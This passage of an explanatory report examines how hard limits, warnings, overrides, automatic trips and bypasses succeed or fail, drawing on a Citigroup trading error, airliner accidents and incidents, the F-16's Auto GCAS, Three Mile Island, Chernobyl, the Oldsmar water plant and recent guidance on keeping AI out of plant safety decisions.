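The FCA found that the main missing control was a hard limit on the value of a whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, and it would have cancelled the whole order. The regulator also criticised the design of the warning box and a control that suspended sales of a share when its price moved too far. Staff had raised that control's threshold from 5 to 15 percent in the turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

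Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London within two weeks. The limit is almost 70 times the size of the intended order, so it should rarely block a genuine one.

### When a prompt is enough

A prompt is probably enough if it appears rarely in normal work, comes before any harm, shows the fact that would expose the error, and applies to an action that people can reverse. Citigroup's final prompt came in time and showed the total, yet it failed. Where an error would be very harmful and hard to undo, the evidence favours adding a hard limit well beyond any command that could be right, and keeping soft warnings for unusual commands within that limit. This works for quantities such as doses and order sizes, but not for the Philadelphia drug pair, because some patients need both drugs and no threshold separates them from the rest. A block on that pair needs an override that takes deliberate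 effort but little time.

This rule rests on evidence from hospitals and a trading desk, where people usually have at least a minute to read a message, but an airliner crew may not have that long. At the speed of the A320 at Warsaw, a pilot who spent three seconds reading a prompt would have used up 250 metres of runway. The override rates may not transfer either, since a pilot who sees a particular warning once in several years is unlikely to get used to ignoring it, but also gets little practice in responding. A cockpit control that grows heavier or needs a distinct second movement can help because the pilot doesn't have to read anything.

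## How pilots take control back from automation

The devices described so far guard against wrong commands from an operator. Pilots also need a way to stop wrong commands from the automation. Aircraft offer four main ways to do this, and each leaves some of the automation in place.

| Way out | What the pilot does | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect button | Presses a button on the control wheel or stick to turn off the autopilot | Envelope protection, and any trim the autopilot has set |
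| Force threshold | Pushes or pulls hard enough for the autopilot to disconnect | The same |
| Cutout switch | Cuts the power to one function, such as the motor that trims the tail | The tail surface, wherever it stopped |
| Simpler control mode | Turns off computers or sensors until the system drops some protections | More manual work and less protection against a stall |

Taking back control does not reverse what the automation has already done, so a pilot who disconnects an autopilot too late may take over an aircraft that is almost impossible to fly.

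An override works only if the crew:

- notices that the automation is doing something wrong
- knows the way out
- has time to use it
- can physically do it

If each of the four conditions holds 9 times in 10 when the ones before it hold, the override works about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). Making one condition certain raises that only to 73 percent. If one condition never holds, the override never works, however much the other three improve.

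### Pushing against the autopilot at Nagoya

On April 26, 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 with 271 people aboard, was approaching Nagoya. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the first officer was flying by hand at about 1,000 feet when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its intended path. The captain told him to cancel the mode, but it stayed active, and one of the pilots then engaged the autopilot.

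The A300's elevators are hinged to the stabiliser, a tail surface about three times as large. The stabiliser tilts to trim the aircraft so that the pilot need not keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The first officer pushed the column forward to descend, which moved the elevators nose-down, but the autopilot, still in go-around mode, tilted the stabiliser nose-up. The two effects largely cancelled out, so the aircraft descended roughly as he wanted while the elevators and stabiliser moved further in opposite directions. In a letter to the FAA, the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1994), calculated that the stabiliser moved for 18 seconds before it reached its limit. The autopilot stayed on for another 12 seconds.

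The autopilot disconnected at about 700 feet, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, its stall protection applied full thrust. Because the engines were mounted under the wings, the added thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over at about 510 feet and pushed the controls fully forward, but the elevators could not overcome the stabiliser. When he tried to climb away, the nose rose to 53 degrees. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

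In most modes, pushing or pulling the control column with more than 15 kilograms of force disconnected the A300's autopilot. In the landing and go-around modes, the pilot could move the elevators this way, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser, a more powerful control surface, however hard the pilot pushed. The manual described this as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot. The arrangement also let pilots help the autopilot join the landing path smoothly.

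The autopilot was engaged for about 30 seconds, long enough for the crew to press the disconnect button on the control wheel. But they had little indication that they needed to. The trim wheels beside them turned almost silently in the dark. According to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), Airbus had originally designed a horn to sound whenever the stabiliser moved. When British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive sounding during automatic landings, it disabled the horn for all autopilot flight, so this crew had no horn to warn them.

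The crew did not know how to get out of go-around mode. The first officer tried the electric trim switch, which normally disconnected the autopilot but did nothing in this mode. The manual presented the override as a safeguard but prohibited pilots from using it when the autopilot was working normally, and it did not explain how to tell when the autopilot was not working normally. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought the captain might not have known the autopilot was on, or might have believed he could keep overriding it, perhaps because of his experience on the Boeing 747.

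Three earlier flights had similar conflicts. In the worst, near Moscow in 1991, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots, and climbed and dived four times before the crew recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force above 400 feet. Airbus labelled the change "recommended", and China Airlines decided to wait until the flight computers needed repair. The investigators concluded that the change would have disconnected the autopilot at Nagoya. French and American regulators made it mandatory after the crash.

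The NTSB wanted the autopilot to disconnect at every altitude when the pilot pushed or pulled hard enough on the column, because the stabiliser could still reach its limit below 400 feet. Airbus thought that pilots would need only slight inputs so close to the ground. Autopilots on Boeing and Douglas aircraft already disconnected this way at any height, and some of these aircraft also had switches that stopped the trim motor when the pilot moved the column against the trim.

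A pilot can trip a force threshold by accident. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines jet descended into the Florida Everglades while its crew worked on a faulty indicator light. One of the pilots had probably leaned on the control column and turned off the autopilot's altitude hold without noticing. A force disconnect therefore needs a clear alert, so that pilots know whether they have taken control.

### Two seconds without a response

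The hard limits on a fly-by-wire Airbus remain active after the pilot disconnects the autopilot. If false data triggers one of those limits, moving the stick may have little effect.

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units, which process measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack, started sending occasional false values. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) traces how the false values got past the safeguards. The flight computers compared all three angle-of-attack readings and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two jumped away from the others, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled a single false value but failed when another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the hold ended.

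The computers pushed the nose down in response to a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back immediately, but the ATSB found that the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it dropped 150 feet. It descended 690 feet in all before he could return it to its cruising height. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling.

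A second, milder dive followed 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first. The controls again did not respond for at least two seconds. The flight computers then automatically dropped to a simpler mode without the angle-of-attack protection, which gave the crew back control without any action on their part. The crew misidentified the new mode because the automatic trim had also failed. The captain flew by hand, using the instruments that still agreed, and landed 47 minutes after the second dive.

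The crew noticed the first dive at once, but no override could have prevented the injuries, because the harmful command lasted less than two seconds. They had more time before the second dive, and a switch that removed the protection might have prevented it if they had worked out that the protection was responsible. They had to look for the cause amid repeated stall and overspeed warnings, nearly all of them false, which they could not silence. Maintenance staff reached by satellite phone suggested turning off one of the flight computers, but the warnings continued.

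Protecting the passengers would have required better logic. The ATSB (2011) records that Airbus redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit could not affect it. The dive was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so testing had little chance of finding the flaw.

### Fifty-five minutes with the stick held back

Designing a system to tolerate one faulty unit does not help when two fail together. On November 5, 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people aboard, was climbing out of Bilbao, Spain, when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees. The third worked, but its readings differed from those of the other two, so the flight computers eventually rejected it. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, describes the incident in its *Interim Report* (2015).

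The frozen angle reading did no harm at first. The angle at which the protection activates falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, because the wing then stalls at a smaller angle. As the A321 accelerated to Mach 0.675, the activation angle fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. The co-pilot noticed something odd about the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. The protection immediately activated and pushed the nose down.

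The co-pilot pulled the stick back by as much as three-quarters of its travel, but the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, having lost about 4,000 feet. To stay level, he had to keep holding the stick more than halfway back. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians.

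| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:03:52 | The crew disconnect the autopilot, and the nose drops |
| 8:05:20 | The aircraft is stable at 27,000 feet with the stick two-thirds back |
| 8:24 | The crew describe the problem to the technicians |
| 8:36 | The crew turn off air-data unit 3, which has the working sensor; nothing changes, so they turn it back on |
| 8:52 | The technicians suggest that sensors 1 and 2 may be frozen |
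| 8:59 | The crew turn off unit 2, and the protection stops |

Turning off the second unit worked because the computers had already rejected the third. With only one source left, the system switched to a simpler mode without the angle-of-attack protection. The captain could then release the stick, and the autopilot worked again.

This crew noticed the problem, had plenty of height and could physically hold the aircraft level, but they didn't know how to disable the protection, and nobody had written down a procedure. They had to disable it indirectly, by turning off sources of data until the computers stopped applying it. The Boeing 777's switch for turning off its flight computers is a much more obvious method, although a crew can also use it when the protection is acting correctly.

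A month later Airbus told crews to turn off two of the three units if this happened, and warned that in some cases even full back stick might not stop the nose from dropping. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributed the jam to water freezing in the sensors and made the emergency procedure mandatory for American operators. The FAA says it later required software that was better at detecting several blocked sensors at once, and in 2019 it proposed or adopted further improvements after more blockages.

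Disconnecting the autopilot was a reasonable response to a suspicious display, but on this flight it let the faulty protection take control of the aircraft. In the JetBlue incident that led to the 2025 A320 recall, the autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost height only briefly, according to AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*. Pilots can choose the right response only if they know which layer of automation has failed.

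### The 737 MAX and its cutout switches

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. At high angles of attack, these engines tended to lift the nose and reduce the force needed on the control column. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. It operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

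The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them if the reading was still high. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. Boeing disabled that cutout for MCAS because the software was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling. The NTSB had praised this kind of protection on other aircraft after the Nagoya crash.

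On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew used two cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor, then trimmed by hand and landed safely. The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The nose-down trim built up and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

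Both crews could use the switches, and the second crew had several minutes to do so. But Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, and its effect did not look like the continuous runaway they had trained for, because it stopped each time they trimmed. A false stall warning and disagreeing speed and altitude displays also drew their attention. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that designers keep important signals from masking each other, for example by giving each a distinct sound or presenting them to different senses. On these flights, one bad sensor produced several alerts, and none identified MCAS.

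On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The pilots knew about the cutout switches and used them to turn off the electric trim about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, but by then the stabiliser was well out of position. With the electric trim off, they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel in the cockpit, and they were unable to do so.

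The trim wheel was hard to turn because the pilots were pulling the column to hold the nose up, which put a heavy load on the stabiliser. That load grows with the square of airspeed, so it is about 85 percent greater at 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, than at 250 knots. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft exceeded that maximum. Older Boeing manuals described relieving the load by briefly letting the nose drop, but the crew were too low to do this. The cutout switches had also turned off the only motor strong enough to correct the trim. More than two minutes later, the crew apparently switched it back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

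Flight 302 shows that pilots must use an override quickly as well as know about it. If they use the cutout within a few seconds, the remaining error is small enough to correct by hand, but after half a minute it may be too large for anyone to correct. Lower thrust would have helped, but the crew were flying close to high ground with a false stall warning, and the normal response to a stall warning is to add thrust.

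According to the US House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within about four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only 1.1 degrees in that time, but the full 2.5 degrees within ten seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The safety case therefore relied on pilots overriding MCAS without establishing that ordinary crews could do so in time.

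The redesigned software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Two readings aren't enough to identify the faulty sensor, but the aircraft rarely needs MCAS, so losing it does little harm. The software also activates MCAS only once for each high-angle event, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. The last change matters most for an override, because pilots pull back on the column first and can do so without diagnosing the fault.

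In December 2022 Congress required two further changes to the MAX: a third estimate of the angle of attack, calculated from other measurements, and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, the longest version, and existing aircraft must have them within three years of that certification. The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the start of 2026, so the law's deadline for existing aircraft cannot fall before 2029.

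### When the aircraft takes control from the pilot

An unconscious pilot cannot use an override. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, become disoriented, or focus so closely on a target that they fly into the ground. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control in the last moments before a crash. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the system predicts collisions using a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position and velocity. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

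Its developers set three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would soon switch off a system that spoiled attacks or made dangerous manoeuvres. To judge what counts as a nuisance, engineers looked at how late pilots were willing to start a recovery. They concluded that an automatic pull-up would not seem premature if it began within about 1.5 seconds of the last moment it could still work.

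An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 450 knots would lose about 1,270 feet in a 5 g pull-out, according to the formula for dive recovery. Before the pull-out, it descends about 540 feet every second, so a 1.5-second margin adds about 800 feet. The system would therefore take over no higher than about 2,070 feet above the ground, plus the height needed to roll upright. A pilot with a reason to dive below that height would have almost no time left to recover by hand.

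Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system. A pilot who sees that the terrain data is wrong can cancel the manoeuvre, which requires no action if the pilot is unconscious. That reverses the usual arrangement, in which the crew must act to stop the automation from causing a crash. This design suits cases where the most likely human error is doing nothing.

One early save involved a pilot in a steep strafing attack, according to Air Force Magazine. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada. The system activated at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

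Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s, for a total of 15 aircraft, the highest count so far. Counting a save is partly a judgement about what would have happened without the system, but the cases in which the pilot was unconscious are hard to dispute. The counts do not include attacks that the system interrupted unnecessarily.

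The laboratory says that flying into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The 98 percent figure comes from an organisation that helped to develop the system. Other forces evidently find the record persuasive. The US Navy will start installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel's F-16s will also get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

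The system would be harder to use on airliners. In the same dive, an aircraft limited to 2.5 g would lose about 3,200 feet in the pull-out, two and a half times as much as the F-16. The system would have to act much earlier, when the pilots might still have a good reason for their course, and it would need to recognise every normal landing. A pilot who intended to crash could cancel the pull-up. Removing the cancel button would prevent this, but leave other crews unable to stop a pull-up triggered by false data.

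## Automatic shutdown in industrial plants and permission to bypass it

Most industrial plants, unlike an airliner in flight, can stop while people work out what has failed. Their main automatic protection is therefore the trip, a shutdown that starts by itself when a measured value such as pressure crosses a limit. A trip takes precedence over the operator's commands, but the operator can deliberately disable it with a bypass, usually for a limited time. Needless trips interrupt production, and a forgotten bypass can leave a plant unprotected, so the industry has detailed rules about who may bypass what, and for how long.

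### Four layers of protection

Suppose a chemical plant feeds a reacting liquid into a steel vessel that normally runs at 10 bar. Four layers of protection keep the vessel from bursting. The figures are illustrative.

| Layer | Pressure at which it acts | What happens | How often it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | 10 bar | A controller adjusts the feed | Once in 10 years |
| Alarm | 12 bar | An operator reduces the feed | 1 time in 10 |
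| Trip | 14 bar | A separate valve shuts off the feed | 1 time in 100 |
| Relief valve | 16 bar | The vessel vents to a safe place | 1 time in 100 |

If the layers fail independently, the vessel bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once in a million years. Without the trip, it bursts once in 10,000 years.

If the controller and the trip shared a pressure sensor, a single fault could both raise the pressure and keep the trip from detecting it. Designers therefore give the trip its own sensors, logic and valve. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) compares a safety system to the net under a tightrope walker, because removing it does not interfere with the walk. A bypass is easy to forget for the same reason, since the plant runs as before with its trip disabled.

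### One trip in numbers

The vessel's trip has three pressure sensors and shuts off the feed when any two of them read above 14 bar.

Engineers rate a trip by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. A sensor stuck at 10 bar looks healthy, so staff discover the fault only when they test it. If such faults occur λ times a year and staff test every T years, a sensor that fails has on average been useless for half the interval:

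one sensor = λT ÷ 2

At a time t after the last test, each sensor has failed with a probability of about λt. Three different pairs could have failed, so the chance that the vote fails is about 3(λt)². Averaged over the whole interval, this gives:

two out of three = (λT)²

If each sensor develops one hidden fault every 50 years and is tested every year, a single sensor fails on 0.01 of demands and the three-sensor vote fails on 0.0004. But some causes, such as a wrong calibration, disable all three sensors together. If these make up 5 percent of faults, they add 0.0005. The shutoff valve, which sticks once in 100 years, adds 0.005, and the logic adds 0.0001. The trip therefore fails on about 0.006 of demands, which meets the target of 0.01. Most of these failures come from the valve, so a fourth sensor would barely reduce the total.

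Now suppose that staff bypass the whole trip for h of the 8,760 hours in a year. During those hours it fails on every demand:

average failure = 0.006 × (1 − h ÷ 8,760) + h ÷ 8,760

| Hours in bypass each year | Nobody stands in for the trip | An operator stands in and succeeds 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 72 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 720 | 0.088 | 0.014 |

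Three days without protection are enough to miss the target. The right-hand column may be too optimistic, because the person standing in for the trip may be the same one who was supposed to answer the alarm at 12 bar. Someone who missed that alarm will probably also miss the pressure reaching 14 bar, and the plant then loses two layers of protection at once.

The formula also assumes that pressure is no more likely to rise during a bypass than at any other time. A rise may be much more likely during start-up. If it were 10 times as likely, 72 hours in bypass would raise the failure probability to about 0.08.

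Bypassing only one of the three sensors adds far less risk. If both remaining sensors must then agree before the plant trips, the sensors' contribution to the failure probability rises to about 0.02 during the bypass, and a 72-hour bypass adds less than 0.0002 to the yearly average. Letting either remaining sensor trip the plant is safer still but causes more needless trips.

### Conditions for a bypass

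Instrumentation Tools, a tutorial site for engineers, lists testing, maintenance and start-up as the usual reasons for a bypass. To test a pressure trip on a running plant, a technician has to simulate dangerous pressure at the sensor without shutting the plant down. A failed sensor needs a bypass while someone replaces it. At start-up, a trip that stops a pump when its flow is too low would prevent the pump from starting, because there is no flow until it runs.

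IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, lets a plant keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute protection reduces the risk enough. Operating procedures must describe this protection and limit how long the bypass lasts, according to clauses quoted in Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* Plants usually put bypass switches behind a key or password, and an alarm or panel light shows that a bypass is active.

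Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the American committee for these standards since 1994, says staff should request the bypass as a temporary change to the plant, assess its risk, and get approval from the instrument engineers, operations and perhaps management. If no other device can do the job, a person must do it, and the plan must state which measurement that person watches, at what value they act, what they do, and whether a human can do it in time. A person watching a gauge is not an adequate substitute if pressure could rise from normal to bursting in 20 seconds.

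The time limit on a bypass should match the repair time that engineers assumed when they calculated the trip's reliability, which is often 72 hours. Marszal says this figure comes from the working week, because a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon can then wait for Monday's day shift to repair it. Although the figure was chosen for convenience, exceeding it once it is in the calculation makes the plant riskier than its owners agreed to. Three days without an incident show very little about a danger expected once in many years, but they make an extension look harmless when the limit expires before the repair is finished.

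An engineer can also bypass a trip from a keyboard by forcing a value in the safety computer. Forcing a pressure reading to 50 percent holds it there whatever the sensor measures, and forcing the result of the vote can prevent the plant from ever tripping. The standard bars forcing as a way of running the plant. It allows forcing for maintenance, but requires procedures and access controls if the safety system stays in service.

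### Three Mile Island: stopping a system that was working

At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators then cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the relief valve stuck open.

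The rising level in the pressurizer misled the operators, and so did a light on the control panel, which showed that a signal had gone out to close the relief valve but not whether the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident. The operators could not silence the unimportant ones, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The leak continued for over two hours.

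Operators also had reason to regard emergency injection as routine. The NRC's *Issue 8* describes a high rate of needless injections during the 1970s. At plants built by the same manufacturer, crews regularly started an injection pump manually after a reactor trip to restore the pressurizer level. People learn to turn off a system that often runs when nothing is wrong, much as they learn to dismiss frequent false warnings.

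Operators at Davis-Besse had made nearly the same error in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and they interfered with the injection pumps because the pressurizer level was rising. The reactor was at only 9 percent power and was not seriously damaged. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but the company sent none.

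An NRC official told the commission about a "mindset" in which the operator was a force for good, so leaving operators out of a safety analysis seemed cautious. Such an analysis allowed for operators failing to help, but not for their turning off equipment that was working.

*IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the NRC issued eight days after the Three Mile Island accident, told plant owners to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. It also set conditions for stopping injection. The NRC soon added an exception for when continuing an automatic action would itself be unsafe, for example if injection threatened the reactor vessel. The exception is necessary, but it returns the decision to operators who may be misreading the plant's condition, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

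### Chernobyl: a shutdown that added power

The Chernobyl disaster of April 26, 1986, is often told as a story about operators who switched off their safety systems. They did disable some of them, for a test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. At Unit 4, staff could bypass a trip by connecting a wire between two terminals. Soviet experts blamed the operators when they presented the accident in Vienna that summer, and international advisers largely accepted their account. Six years later, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) corrected it:

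| Disabled protection | Was this allowed? | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval | None |
| Trip on low water in the steam drums | It would have been, but a second trip setting stayed active | None |
| Trip when both turbines stop | Yes, procedures required it at low power | The trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |

Nuclear Engineering International puts the likely effect of disabling the turbine trip at a delay of 39 seconds.

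The shutdown system was itself dangerous. Each control rod had a section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a length of graphite. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the descending graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, the power there rose before the absorber arrived, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

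The effect mattered only if nearly all the rods were withdrawn, as they were that night. Reactor power had dropped almost to nothing during preparations, and the crew pulled rods out to raise it. They settled for 200 megawatts, although the test plan called for at least 700. Operating rules required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 rods in the core. Later calculations put the actual reserve at eight, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*. When the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods probably added the final surge of power. The IAEA's advisers consider this probably decisive, but accept that nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

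A ban on bypasses would therefore not have saved the reactor, which lacked a restriction on withdrawing rods. An interlock based on the 15-rod reserve would have been hard to build, because the computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure and became unreliable during the test. A simple stop that kept every rod partly inserted would have needed no calculation. After tests at another Soviet plant revealed the problem in 1983, the reactor's design organisation told other plants it would restrict full withdrawal, but it never did.

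Chernobyl also lacked separate systems for control and shutdown. Operators used the same set of rods to adjust power from minute to minute and to shut the reactor down. Adjusting power this way removed the shutdown protection without anyone using a bypass.

After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet authorities prohibited bypassing the emergency protection while a reactor was at power and introduced a two-key system. These measures were sensible because the plant had treated bypasses lightly, running at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling blocked. But changes to the control rods and the physics of the core, not the new bypass rules, addressed the causes of this accident.

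At Three Mile Island, the operators wrongly overrode a correct automatic action, so a restriction on stopping the pumps would have prevented the damage. At Chernobyl, the automatic action was harmful, and no override could have helped because nobody in the control room knew that pressing the button could raise the power. Before a designer makes a protective action hard to stop, someone has to show that it is safe from every state the operators can reach.

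### The first 30 minutes

Nuclear regulators now expect a reactor to survive the start of an accident without operator action. Under ONR's guidance for British inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), safety systems should start automatically if a fault develops quickly, and safety should not depend on operator action for about 30 minutes. ONR counts this time from when control room staff learn that the safety system is needed, while the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the fault itself.

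The half-hour figure is based on the premise that operators are most likely to err just after something goes wrong, when alarms are sounding and they do not yet understand the situation. It does not come from measurements of how long people need. The rule requires designers to provide enough automatic cooling for half an hour, which removes the need for hurried decisions.

Suppose a fault starts to drain a cooling tank, and someone must switch to a second tank within 50 minutes of the alarm. Analysis shows that operators need 20 minutes to diagnose the fault and 10 to make the switch. The plant's safety case can't assume they begin the switch before 30 minutes, so it has them finishing at 40, with 10 minutes to spare. If the first tank lasted only 35 minutes, a real crew would probably still manage, finishing at 30. But the design would break the rule because the assumed finish at 40 minutes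 would be too late, and the plant would need a bigger tank or an automatic switch.

The rule still lets operators start a safety system before it starts automatically, and repair or restart one that has failed, as the crew at Davis-Besse did in 1985. But they should not be able to disable or weaken a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it. The rule makes early action generally unnecessary but blocks only this kind. Under it, the operators at Three Mile Island could have added cooling water at any time, but the controls would have prevented them from reducing it while the signal lasted.

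The arrangement gives priority to whichever command makes the plant safer. This works for a reactor because inserting rods and adding water are nearly always right, so the system should rarely block an operator wrongly. An aircraft has no equivalent, because pushing the nose down can prevent a stall or cause a crash, depending on the situation. Even in a reactor, the signal can be false and the usual safe action can be wrong, as the NRC's concern about the vessel shows. ONR's wording protects a "correct safety system action", but the control logic can check correctness only against its own signals.

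ONR allows departures from the 30-minute assumption where the task is simple. A crane driver who is already handling a load can respond to an alarm in much less than half an hour, because the right response is always to stop. ONR also does not apply the assumption to severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed to withstand. It has since opened a consultation on *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a new edition of the principles behind the guide.

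### A dangerous setting at a water plant

The water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, which supplies about 15,000 customers, adds small amounts of sodium hydroxide, or lye, to control the water's acidity. On February 5, 2021, someone raised the lye setting from 100 parts per million to 11,100, a level that could burn anyone who drank the water, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study* (2025).

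*Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021) is the original account. At 8:00 that morning, an operator noticed someone using the plant's remote access system but wasn't concerned, because supervisors often logged in that way. At 1:30 p.m., the operator saw a remote user open the controls and raise the lye setting. The operator then changed it back.

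Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reports that Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, told an industry panel two years after the event that it was probably an error by the employee who had reported it. Braithwaite had stood beside the sheriff at the 2021 press conference. The FBI told WTSP, a local television station, that it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. This does not confirm Braithwaite's account, and the sheriff's office said its own investigation was still open.

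Who was right makes little difference to the design of the controls, because in either case the system accepted a value 111 times the normal one. No harm resulted because somebody reversed the command within minutes, and officials pointed to two further protections. The sheriff, quoted in FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*, said the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to enter the supply. Braithwaite told Connecticut Public (2021) that sensors throughout the system would also have raised an alarm as the acidity changed.

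These were range checks on the water, so they would have acted only after the dangerous command took effect. The published accounts do not describe a range check on the setting itself, which is about as cheap as an interlock can be. If the plant never needs more than, say, 300 parts per million, the software can reject any higher setting, whether it comes from an attacker, a supervisor or an employee who mistyped. A skilled intruder might be able to change that limit, but a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount would still prevent an overdose.

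### Artificial intelligence in the control room

Industrial plants have used machine learning for years, mainly to predict when equipment will fail. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using newer kinds. The guidance says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, citing their tendency to invent plausible but false information.

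Another reason to keep language models out of the trip applies however capable they become. A plant can rely on a trip because engineers know roughly how often each part fails and can test it. Language models usually include some randomness, so the same readings may not produce the same answer twice, and there is no established way to assign a model a failure probability such as 0.006. A very capable model could still be useful above the trip, where a wrong suggestion has to pass through several more layers of protection before it does any harm.

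CISA advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, and to ensure that any AI-run process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should set thresholds for switching in advance, write down how to bypass or replace the AI, and practise running the plant without it, since people who rely on it may lose the skill. CISA acknowledges that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice. Human approval is then a weak safeguard, for the reasons that led nuclear regulators to the 30-minute rule, and the plant has to rely on the separate trip.

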